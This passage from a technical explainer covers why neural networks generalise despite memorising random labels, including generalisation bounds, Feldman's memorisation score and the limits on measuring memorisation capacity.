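| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% |

After training on random labels, all four networks classified about 10% of new images correctly, which is chance level. Inception's gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the images and training settings were the same.

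This rules out explanations of generalisation that rely on a bound determined only by the hypothesis class, the inputs and the training procedure. Such a bound has the same value for true and random labels. To be valid for random labels it must allow a gap of 90 points, so it cannot guarantee a smaller gap for true labels. Zhang and colleagues applied this reasoning to VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability, which measures the most that replacing one training example can change the model's loss.

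All of these networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but their generalisation gaps on the true labels ranged from 14 to 49 points. Memorisation capacity therefore can't be used even to rank them by how well they generalise.

The results on ImageNet were similar. An Inception network without regularisation reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million images with random labels from 1,000 classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network classified 59.8% of new images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

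The CIFAR-10 networks in the table had good results on true labels without regularisation, so regularisation does not explain those results. Adding weight decay and randomly cropped training images raised Inception's accuracy on new images by only about 3 points. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where dropout, weight decay and data augmentation together added 18 points. But with dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of random labels.

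Zhang and colleagues also replaced only some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. The networks still fitted every training label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. They evidently learned the pattern in the remaining correct labels and memorised the random ones in the same training run.

### Networks learn simple patterns first

Arpit and colleagues accepted that networks can memorise noise, but argued that they learn real data differently. When the team gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images, the network learned the general pattern first and memorised the random labels later. Its accuracy on new images peaked before its training accuracy was high, then fell as it fitted the random labels.

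Other measurements support this account. Arpit and colleagues found that some examples were consistently easier to learn than others, and that these differences were much larger with real data than with random data. They also found that with real data only some training examples had a large effect on the loss later in training, while with random data nearly all of them did.

One estimate of the complexity of what a network has learned is the share of new images that lie close to a boundary between classes. An image counts as close if changing each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change the network's answer. In experiments, this share grew during training and was higher for networks trained on noise. In networks trained on partly random labels, it rose sharply when they began to fit the noise.

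Dropout greatly reduced how well networks fitted random labels, but had little effect on their accuracy on new images when they were trained on true labels. Much of the ability to memorise noise therefore seems unnecessary for learning CIFAR-10. These experiments show the order in which networks learn, but do not explain it. Arpit and colleagues suggested that the layered structure of networks favours general patterns, and called for measures of capacity that account for the data.

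The Xu–Raginsky bound also depends on the data, because it needs only the amount of information that an algorithm stores about data from the actual source. That amount can be far below the algorithm's capacity, as the majority-vote example showed, and a test on random labels does not measure it. Comparing results on true and random labels, as Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did, uses information about the data that capacity leaves out.

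### Bounds that depend on the trained network

The argument from random labels does not apply to a bound whose value depends on the trained classifier, because such a bound can be small after training on true labels and large after training on random ones.

PAC-Bayes bounds work this way. Before seeing the data, we choose a probability distribution P over classifiers. Training then produces a second distribution Q, for example by adding random noise to the trained parameters. In a common version of the bound, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the average true error under Q exceeds the average training error by at most

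√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

KL(Q‖P) measures, in nats, how far training moved the distribution from P to Q. Averaged over training sets, it is at least the mutual information between the data and the model, with equality for the best possible P. So the bound can be tight only if P was a good guess about where training would end.

Compression gives a related bound. If a code fixed in advance can describe the trained network in B bits, then B ln 2 replaces the KL term. For the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet, guaranteeing a generalisation gap below 0.5 requires a description of about 115 kilobytes or less. Random labels have no pattern, so a network that memorises many of them cannot have a short description.

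Many PAC-Bayes and compression bounds apply only to a modified network. According to *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019), the bounds for unmodified deep networks at that time were too large to be useful for realistic datasets. Most of those bounds depended on norms, which measure the size of the weights or their distance from their starting values.

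Even for simple models, the norm can be a misleading guide to generalisation. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST collection of handwritten digits exactly, using a method that picks the solution with the smallest norm. Preprocessing the images halved the error on new digits from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

Nagarajan and Kolter found a more serious problem when they trained five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes, updating the parameters after every example. With n training examples, the error on new digits fell as n^−0.43, while the norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Quadrupling the training set would thus cut the error by about 45% and multiply the bounds by at least 2.6. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

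### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

The Rademacher bound and most of the norm-based bounds rely on uniform convergence, so they limit the gap for every classifier in some set at once. Shrinking the set to the classifiers that training produces can tighten these bounds, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear classifier for which even the tightened bound is too loose to be useful.

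Each input in their example has a few signal features, which determine its class, and a huge number of noise features, which are random. Gradient descent starts from zero and takes one step for each example. The signal weights come to point in the right direction, while the noise weights become a sum of the noise in all the training inputs, added for class A and subtracted for class B. The classifier answers A if its weighted total is positive. For inputs of class A, the totals are approximately:

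| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier is right on the training set and almost always right on new examples, because new noise is nearly unrelated to the stored noise. But it gets every training example wrong if we reverse the noise.

The noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of possible datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has its own bad dataset, which it gets entirely wrong despite a true error near zero. Together these bad datasets are as common as ordinary ones, so the bound cannot exclude them all, and its value cannot be much below 1.

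The noise weights in this example record information about the training set but do almost no harm to predictions on new data. A classifier can therefore store a lot of information about its training set and still have a very small generalisation gap.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units. It learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its error on new points fell as the training set grew. But when the researchers moved each training point to the matching place on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all the moved points wrong.

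They showed that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in these settings. Setting the noise weights to zero produces a classifier with a good bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier. Their result does not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, or for other data. It also does not conflict with classical learning theory. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, uniform convergence can be necessary for a problem to be learnable in general and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular distribution.

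### The debate in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much generalisation bounds can explain. A 2026 blog post, *Re: uniform convergence bounds, you say*, describes Nagarajan and Kolter's paper as "the proverbial final nail in the coffin" for attempts to rescue uniform convergence with data-dependent bounds. In a later post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the same author is more positive about other theoretical work, especially on networks of infinite width or depth. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for a "learning mechanics" that would predict how training behaves using simplified calculations.

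*Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives generalisation bounds through surrogate models, and cites a 2025 paper by Than and Phan on non-vacuous bounds for unmodified networks. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that many PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights of language models are vacuous, and gets tighter bounds for the choice of prompt by using a more informative prior P. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning.

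A bound can be non-vacuous and still guarantee little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of internal features that a language model uses instead of its parameter count. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound guarantees that GPT-2 Small has an average loss of at most 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for a uniform guess. With 32,000 samples, the bound is 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound with 200,000 samples is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for a uniform guess.

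### A memorisation score for each example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation for individual training examples. Train the algorithm many times with example i in the training set and many times without it. The memorisation score is

mem(i) = P(correct on i when trained with i) − P(correct on i when trained without i).

The score is high if the algorithm gets the example right only when trained on its label. A photograph of a typical cat will usually score near 0, because the algorithm can learn to classify it from the other cat photographs in the training set.

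The average score is almost exactly the generalisation gap. Averaged over examples and training sets, the first probability is 1 minus the training error. In the second, example i is new to the classifier, so the average is 1 minus the true error after training on n − 1 examples. Subtracting gives

average score = true error with n − 1 examples − training error.

(The right-hand side has the opposite sign in Feldman's Lemma 4.2.) Leaving out one example hardly changes the true error when the dataset is large.

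In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Inception's gap of 14.25 points with true labels means that the scores of the 50,000 training images add up to about 7,100. With random labels, they add up to about 45,000. The network has the same capacity in both cases, but with random labels about six times as many of its correct answers depend on having seen the image's own label. For the perceptron with one hidden layer, the total with true labels is about 24,700.

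On random labels, the average score also equals the algorithm's accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. Dividing it by 1 − 1/k, for k classes, gives the guess-corrected fraction of labels stored. This fraction is 100% for Inception, because it would have guessed the other 5,000 labels correctly anyway.

### Why memorising rare examples can help

Less memorisation can mean a smaller gap between training error and true error, but it does not always make an algorithm better. The true error is the training error plus the gap, and an algorithm that does not memorise may make more errors on both training data and new data.

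Feldman's argument starts from the observation that classes contain many subgroups, many of them rare. Photographs of birds, for example, show different species from different angles and in different surroundings. A training set will include some subgroups only once. If the label of such a photograph can't be inferred from the rest of the data, the algorithm has to memorise the label to get it right. Memorising it also helps the algorithm label new photographs from the same subgroup.

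How much memorising a single example helps depends on how common its subgroup is. If the subgroup's frequency is about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, memorising the example reduces the true error by about 1/n. If the subgroup is far rarer, there is almost no benefit. An algorithm that has seen only one example of a subgroup cannot determine whether the subgroup is common enough to matter, so it has to memorise useless outliers to avoid missing useful examples. Some wrong labels are worth memorising for the same reason, as long as the label was the most likely one before anyone knew it was wrong.

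In Feldman's basic model, each single example that an algorithm gets wrong adds τ to its expected error, where τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculated τ for 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, with the i-th most common subgroup having a frequency proportional to 1/i. In this case τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only one from their subgroup. With ten equally likely classes, an algorithm that guesses the labels of these examples gets 90% of them wrong. Its expected error is therefore higher than the best possible by about

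0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The best possible error in this example is about 15%. If nearly all subgroups were common, few would appear only once and memorisation would bring little benefit.

The model assumes that learning one example helps with others in its subgroup. Feldman proved that this holds for certain linear classifiers when the subgroups are sufficiently distinct, and argued that it is likely for neural networks. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later estimated memorisation scores on standard image collections. Removing the high-scoring images from the training set significantly reduced accuracy on new images. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images in which the network had to memorise the training image to get the test image right. *Reason to Rote* (2025) cites findings on language models that support the same view.

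Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single example, provides indirect evidence. A strongly private algorithm cannot memorise individual labels. Feldman cites a study in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Private training also adds noise, so lost memorisation may not account for the whole drop. But other work found that private models mostly fail on outliers and unusual examples.

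The dropout results of Arpit and colleagues seem to contradict Feldman, because they show less memorisation of noise without lower accuracy. Feldman replied that almost all the regularised networks still had nearly perfect training accuracy on the true labels but at most 78% accuracy on new images, so they must have memorised many real labels. Two kinds of regularisation lowered training accuracy on true labels to around 97%. With those two, networks that fitted fewer random labels also did worse on new images.

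### Suppressing memorisation during training

Reducing memorisation can lower the Rademacher bound while the error on new data rises, because the bound is only an upper limit. This may be why Becker and colleagues got mixed results when they tested a penalty on memorisation. The penalty raised a vision transformer's accuracy on new ImageNet images by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%, but lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

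The penalty changed the rest of the network whenever the extra output layer (the random label prediction head) predicted a random label correctly. With 100,000 different random labels on ImageNet, lucky guesses accounted for almost none of the head's accuracy of about 70% without the penalty.

On ImageNet, the penalty lowered training accuracy as well as raising test accuracy, and both changes narrowed the gap between them. Giving each image a new random label in every epoch, which leaves nothing to memorise, removed the improvement. On CIFAR-100, the penalty did not change training accuracy. An earlier version of the method, in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, had also reduced memorisation on CIFAR-100 without improving accuracy.

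Becker and colleagues explain the difference by how well the training set covers each class. With enough examples, a network that cannot memorise has to rely on features that are typical of the class. With too few, the training images may share features only by accident, so comparing a new image with individual examples is safer. This resembles Feldman's argument about rare subgroups.

They tested the explanation in several ways:

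- A vision transformer on CIFAR-100 also lost accuracy, so the type of network does not explain the different results.
- On smaller subsets of ImageNet the network memorised more, but the penalty improved accuracy only when a large part of the dataset was available.
- When some ImageNet labels were wrong, the penalty improved accuracy substantially, as expected if memorising those labels does only harm.
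- On a version of ImageNet with very unequal classes, the network with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. Larger classes sometimes improved and sometimes did not.

These results fit the explanation, but the number of images per class cannot be the only factor. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, well above 80, and the penalty still did harm. This may be partly because its test set contains near-copies of training images, so memorisation helps on the test. Becker and colleagues found that the penalty did less harm on a version of the dataset without these copies.

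Where a network memorises also matters. The penalty on ImageNet acted through a head on the last of the transformer's twelve layers. Heads on layers 2 to 6 became better at predicting random labels, so the network had moved some of the information about individual images to earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to all twelve layers, memorisation fell throughout the network but accuracy on new images did not improve. They suggest this penalty was too harsh. The improvement from the original penalty may therefore depend more on where the network keeps information about individual images than on how much it keeps.

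Random label accuracy and Feldman's score measure different things, although both are called memorisation. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between them across individual images was only 0.08. If the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of the same unusual bird, each helps the network classify the other, so both have low Feldman scores even if the network has memorised them. Their random labels are independent, so a head can predict both only if the network's representation distinguishes the two photographs.

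## Why there is no general estimator

No method exists that can estimate an arbitrary learning algorithm's memorisation capacity, with a known margin of error, from a reasonable number of runs. An experiment can show that an algorithm stores at least a certain number of labels, but showing that it could not store more is much harder.

### Untested data

Bashir and colleagues define capacity as a maximum over all data distributions, but an experiment covers only a few. Suppose an algorithm stores every label if the first training input begins with one particular string of 100 bits, and otherwise ignores the labels. With random inputs, this happens in about one in 10^30 training sets, so an experimenter would conclude that the capacity is zero. But if the data distribution produces only inputs that begin with that string, the algorithm stores every label.

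Real algorithms are less extreme, though quadratic discriminant analysis recalled 63% of the random labels on one dataset and all of them on another. Morris and colleagues measured the capacity of language models only on uniformly random tokens. This is sensible because uniform tokens carry the most information each, but a network may not store the most bits in total from such data.

### Solutions that training misses

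Every result from training is only a lower bound on representational capacity, because a better solution may exist that training never finds.

The linear classifier whose weights are all +1 or −1 shows how large the shortfall can be, because its capacity is known to be about 0.833 random labels per weight. Li, Schramm and Zhou (2024), in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron*, compare this with what efficient algorithms achieve. For 1,000 weights, the figures are roughly:

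| Method | Random labels fitted |
|---|---|
| Best possible weights | 833 |
| Belief propagation, in simulations | 740 |
| Algorithm of Li and colleagues, proved | 100 |
| Best earlier algorithm with a proof | 5 |

Belief propagation passes estimates back and forth between the weights and the labelled examples until the estimates stop changing. Li and colleagues' algorithm first lets each weight take any value between −1 and +1, which makes the problem easy to solve, and then rounds the weights step by step.

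Nearly all solutions to this problem are isolated, which suggests they should be hard to find. In a symmetric version of the problem, efficient algorithms succeed by finding unusual solutions that have many others nearby. Gong and Li proved that in both versions, solutions with exponentially many neighbours are an exponentially small fraction of the total. The existence of many solutions is therefore weak evidence that training will find one.

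The shortfall depends on the task, so multiplying by a fixed factor would not correct it. Li and colleagues proved that their algorithm fits nearly as many labels as the best possible weights when every input must be on the correct side of the boundary by a large margin. When inputs may be on the wrong side by a large amount κ, the algorithm falls short by a factor that grows roughly as κ².

Limited training time has a similar effect on neural networks. In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, a transformer stored about 3.6 million bits on datasets of various sizes, but only 2.95 million bits when trained on 4 million sequences and 1.98 million bits when trained on 8 million sequences. They expected the two lower totals to keep rising with more training. If they had tried only the largest dataset, they would have underestimated the capacity by almost half.

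### The ceiling set by the parameters

Without a formula for the growth function, the only general upper bound is the size of the trained model, which is WB bits for a network with W parameters of B bits each. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that if the network's layout can also vary, recording it takes about W log W more bits.

Morris and colleagues measured an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for 16-bit transformers, so the representational capacity lies between about 3.5 and 16 bits per parameter. For 32-bit parameters, the range is 3.8 to 32. Higher precision thus makes the capacity more uncertain, although the measured amount hardly changes.

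Some parameter settings produce identical outputs, but counting each set of duplicates once barely lowers the upper bound. For example, reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the network's outputs if each unit keeps its connections. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 incoming 16-bit weights each takes up 16 million bits, and the order of the units accounts for only about 8,500 of them.

Nor can a better proof lower the ceiling much for every network and precision. Vardi and colleagues constructed networks that come within logarithmic factors of it. Their method works in three stages:

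1. Project the inputs onto a line so that they are at least a fixed distance apart.
2. Divide the points into groups, and write the positions and labels of each group into the binary digits of two large weights.
3. Use further layers to read the digits one point at a time until a position matches the input, then output the label stored with it.

For a million inputs, the construction needs more than 40 bits just to record the position of one point. As it stands, it does not fit into 16-bit weights, so it does not establish the capacity of a 16-bit network. Vardi and colleagues also left open whether gradient descent can find solutions with far fewer parameters than examples.

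For k-nearest neighbours there is no fixed ceiling at all, because the model grows with the training set.

### Guarantees from a limited number of runs

To measure the mutual information between training sets and models directly, we would collect samples, each consisting of a fresh dataset and the model trained on it. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that such samples can guarantee very little about this quantity.

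Their theorem covers any procedure that turns N samples into a lower bound and works for every distribution, in the sense that the bound is correct with a probability of at least 99%. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the bound it gives is no higher than

2 ln N + 5 nats.

A thousand training runs can therefore guarantee at most about 27 bits, and a million runs about 47. Guaranteeing 1,000 bits would take about 10^149 runs.

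Samples cannot distinguish a huge number of possible outcomes from a merely large one. Suppose 1,000 training runs produce 1,000 different models. Even if the algorithm could produce only 100 million models, all equally likely, the chance of seeing any model twice would be 0.5%. The result is consistent with an algorithm whose models carry no more than log2(100 million), or about 27 bits. A bound that holds for every distribution has to allow for this possibility.

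The limit of log2 K bits on estimates from the labeling distribution matrix applied to one formula, but this theorem covers every estimator with such a guarantee. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a related version with a limit of ln N and concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a proof by Belghazi and colleagues, who had claimed that far fewer samples were enough.

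Estimates without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos proposed estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. In a test on artificial data with a mutual information of 106.3 nats, their method gave 104.2, while six other estimators gave between 4.9 and 62. But they tuned every estimator using the correct answer, which is unknown in practice.

### How random labels help

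A test on random labels partly avoids the theorem because the experimenter chooses the distribution. The entropy of n uniform labels from k classes is exactly n log2 k bits, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate it from samples and only needs an upper limit on the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the model is known. McAllester and Stratos show that this is much easier, because the average code length is an upper limit on entropy, and the sampling error in that average shrinks as 1/√N.

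Suppose a lookup table recalls all 1,000 random binary labels in each of 100 runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be 99% confident that its expected accuracy is at least 84.8%. That accuracy implies at least 386 bits of information about the labels. If the distribution were unknown, the theorem would limit the guarantee from 100 runs to about 20 bits. With 10,000 perfect runs, the guarantee rises to about 887 bits, close to the true 1,000 bits.

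The guarantee covers only the label information in the classifier's answers. It also applies to just one distribution, so it gives no upper limit on the capacity.

### Overfitting and the halting problem

Bashir and colleagues proved that no program can examine the code of an arbitrary classification algorithm and decide whether it will overfit a given dataset. Their proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

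Take any program M and input w. From these, they construct a learning algorithm that does the following:

1. It starts with a classifier that gets every training label wrong and guesses at random on all other inputs.
2. It runs M on w.
3. If M stops, it replaces the classifier with a lookup table that holds all the training labels and still guesses on other inputs.

The first classifier has a training error of 100% and a lower true error, so by the usual definition it does not overfit. The lookup table has a training error of zero and a higher true error, so it overfits. The algorithm therefore ends up overfitting if and only if M halts, so a program that could always detect overfitting could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

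Sehra and colleagues used the same method for their companion result on underfitting. Their two-step algorithm starts with the constant classifier and switches to the one that stores its training example only if M stops, so it underfits at every step if and only if M runs forever.

Rong and colleagues conclude that no method can perfectly predict label recording scores for arbitrary algorithms and datasets. Allowing rough predictions would not help, because the algorithm that Bashir and colleagues constructed recalls either all of its training labels or none of them. Even a prediction that was always within 40 percentage points would therefore reveal whether M stops.

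These proofs rule out a universal predictor, but we can still measure one algorithm run for a fixed time. We can find out how many labels an algorithm recalls after 100 epochs by running it for 100 epochs. The difficulty arises only when there is no time limit. If M stops, a long enough run will show it, but if M hasn't stopped yet, it might still stop later. Similarly, longer training can raise a lower bound on capacity, but if the bound stops rising, that doesn't prove it has reached the maximum.

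The proof requires unlimited running time and enough working memory to run M. Bashir and colleagues suggest that it depends on unlimited capacity, because the algorithm can memorise a dataset of any complexity, but the argument also works with a training set of one example, for which a table with one entry is enough.

The results also don't show how hard the question is for ordinary algorithms. We can prove that 1-nearest-neighbour recalls every training label when no two inputs are identical. Bashir and colleagues note that imperfect detectors remain possible, and Sehra and colleagues suggest looking at algorithms of fixed capacity.

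### Testing an estimator on known cases

Since no estimator can work for every algorithm, a proposed one should at least give the right answer where the answer is known. Three simple algorithms make a useful test:

- a lookup table with 100 entries, trained on 1,000 random binary labels
- a threshold on a line, trained on 1,000 random binary labels, with the leftmost threshold chosen when several fit equally well
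- a linear classifier with 1,000 real-valued weights, trained on 1,900 random binary labels by a method that finds a perfect fit whenever one exists

The threshold can go in 1,001 places, so its answers carry at most 9.97 bits. With random labels, the best place can be almost anywhere, and the answers carry more than 9 bits. The best threshold has an average accuracy of about 52.5%, by the theory of random walks. The linear classifier can fit about 99% of all labelings of 1,900 inputs in general position, so it will normally get every label right.

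| Algorithm | Correct answer (bits) | Raw count | Guess-corrected count | Information bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100 | 550 | 100 | 7 |
| Threshold | 9 to 10 | 525 | 49 | 2 |
| Linear classifier | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |

None of the three conversions is right in every test case. The guess-corrected count is right for the lookup table, but for the threshold it is about five times the information that the answers can carry. The information bound is never too high, but it misses 93% of what the lookup table stores. All three conversions are right for the linear classifier, so that case mainly tests the optimiser. If training perfectly fits only 1,000 labels, as least squares does, all three estimates will be too low.

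The linear classifier with one-bit weights is a good addition to the test. Any estimate above 1 bit per weight must be wrong, and an estimate well below 0.74 suggests that a better training method is available.

Comparing one estimator with another gives weaker evidence. Becker and colleagues attached a random label prediction head to networks training on real labels, and compared its accuracy with that of ordinary training on random labels. The two accuracies were strongly correlated across convolutional networks of different widths, trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, so both methods rank these networks in much the same way. But nobody knows the networks' true capacities, so the comparison cannot show that either accuracy converts correctly into a number of stored labels or bits.

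Even if an estimator passed the test, it might not work for neural networks. The 1994 VC dimension method succeeded on linear classifiers, but that did not prove it would work for neural networks.

### What a capacity figure must state

Published figures for neural networks range from about 0.8 to 6 bits per parameter. Two figures are comparable only if both state the following:

- The data, including the kind of input and the dataset sizes tried. When Attri and Guth raised the batch size and learning rate along with the size of the training set, doubling the number of randomly labelled photographs required a network about 27% to 39% wider. For random pixels, the increase was between 45% and 91%.
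- The number of classes, or of possible tokens, which determines how many bits each one carries.
- The training budget, including the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, regularisation, number of steps and stopping rule.
- The scoring rule, including how a total becomes a figure per parameter. Song and Ye fitted a straight line with a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter and a starting value of 625 bits. For their smallest network, dividing the fitted total by the number of parameters gives about 0.90 instead.
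- The numerical precision of the parameters, and which parameters the figure counts.
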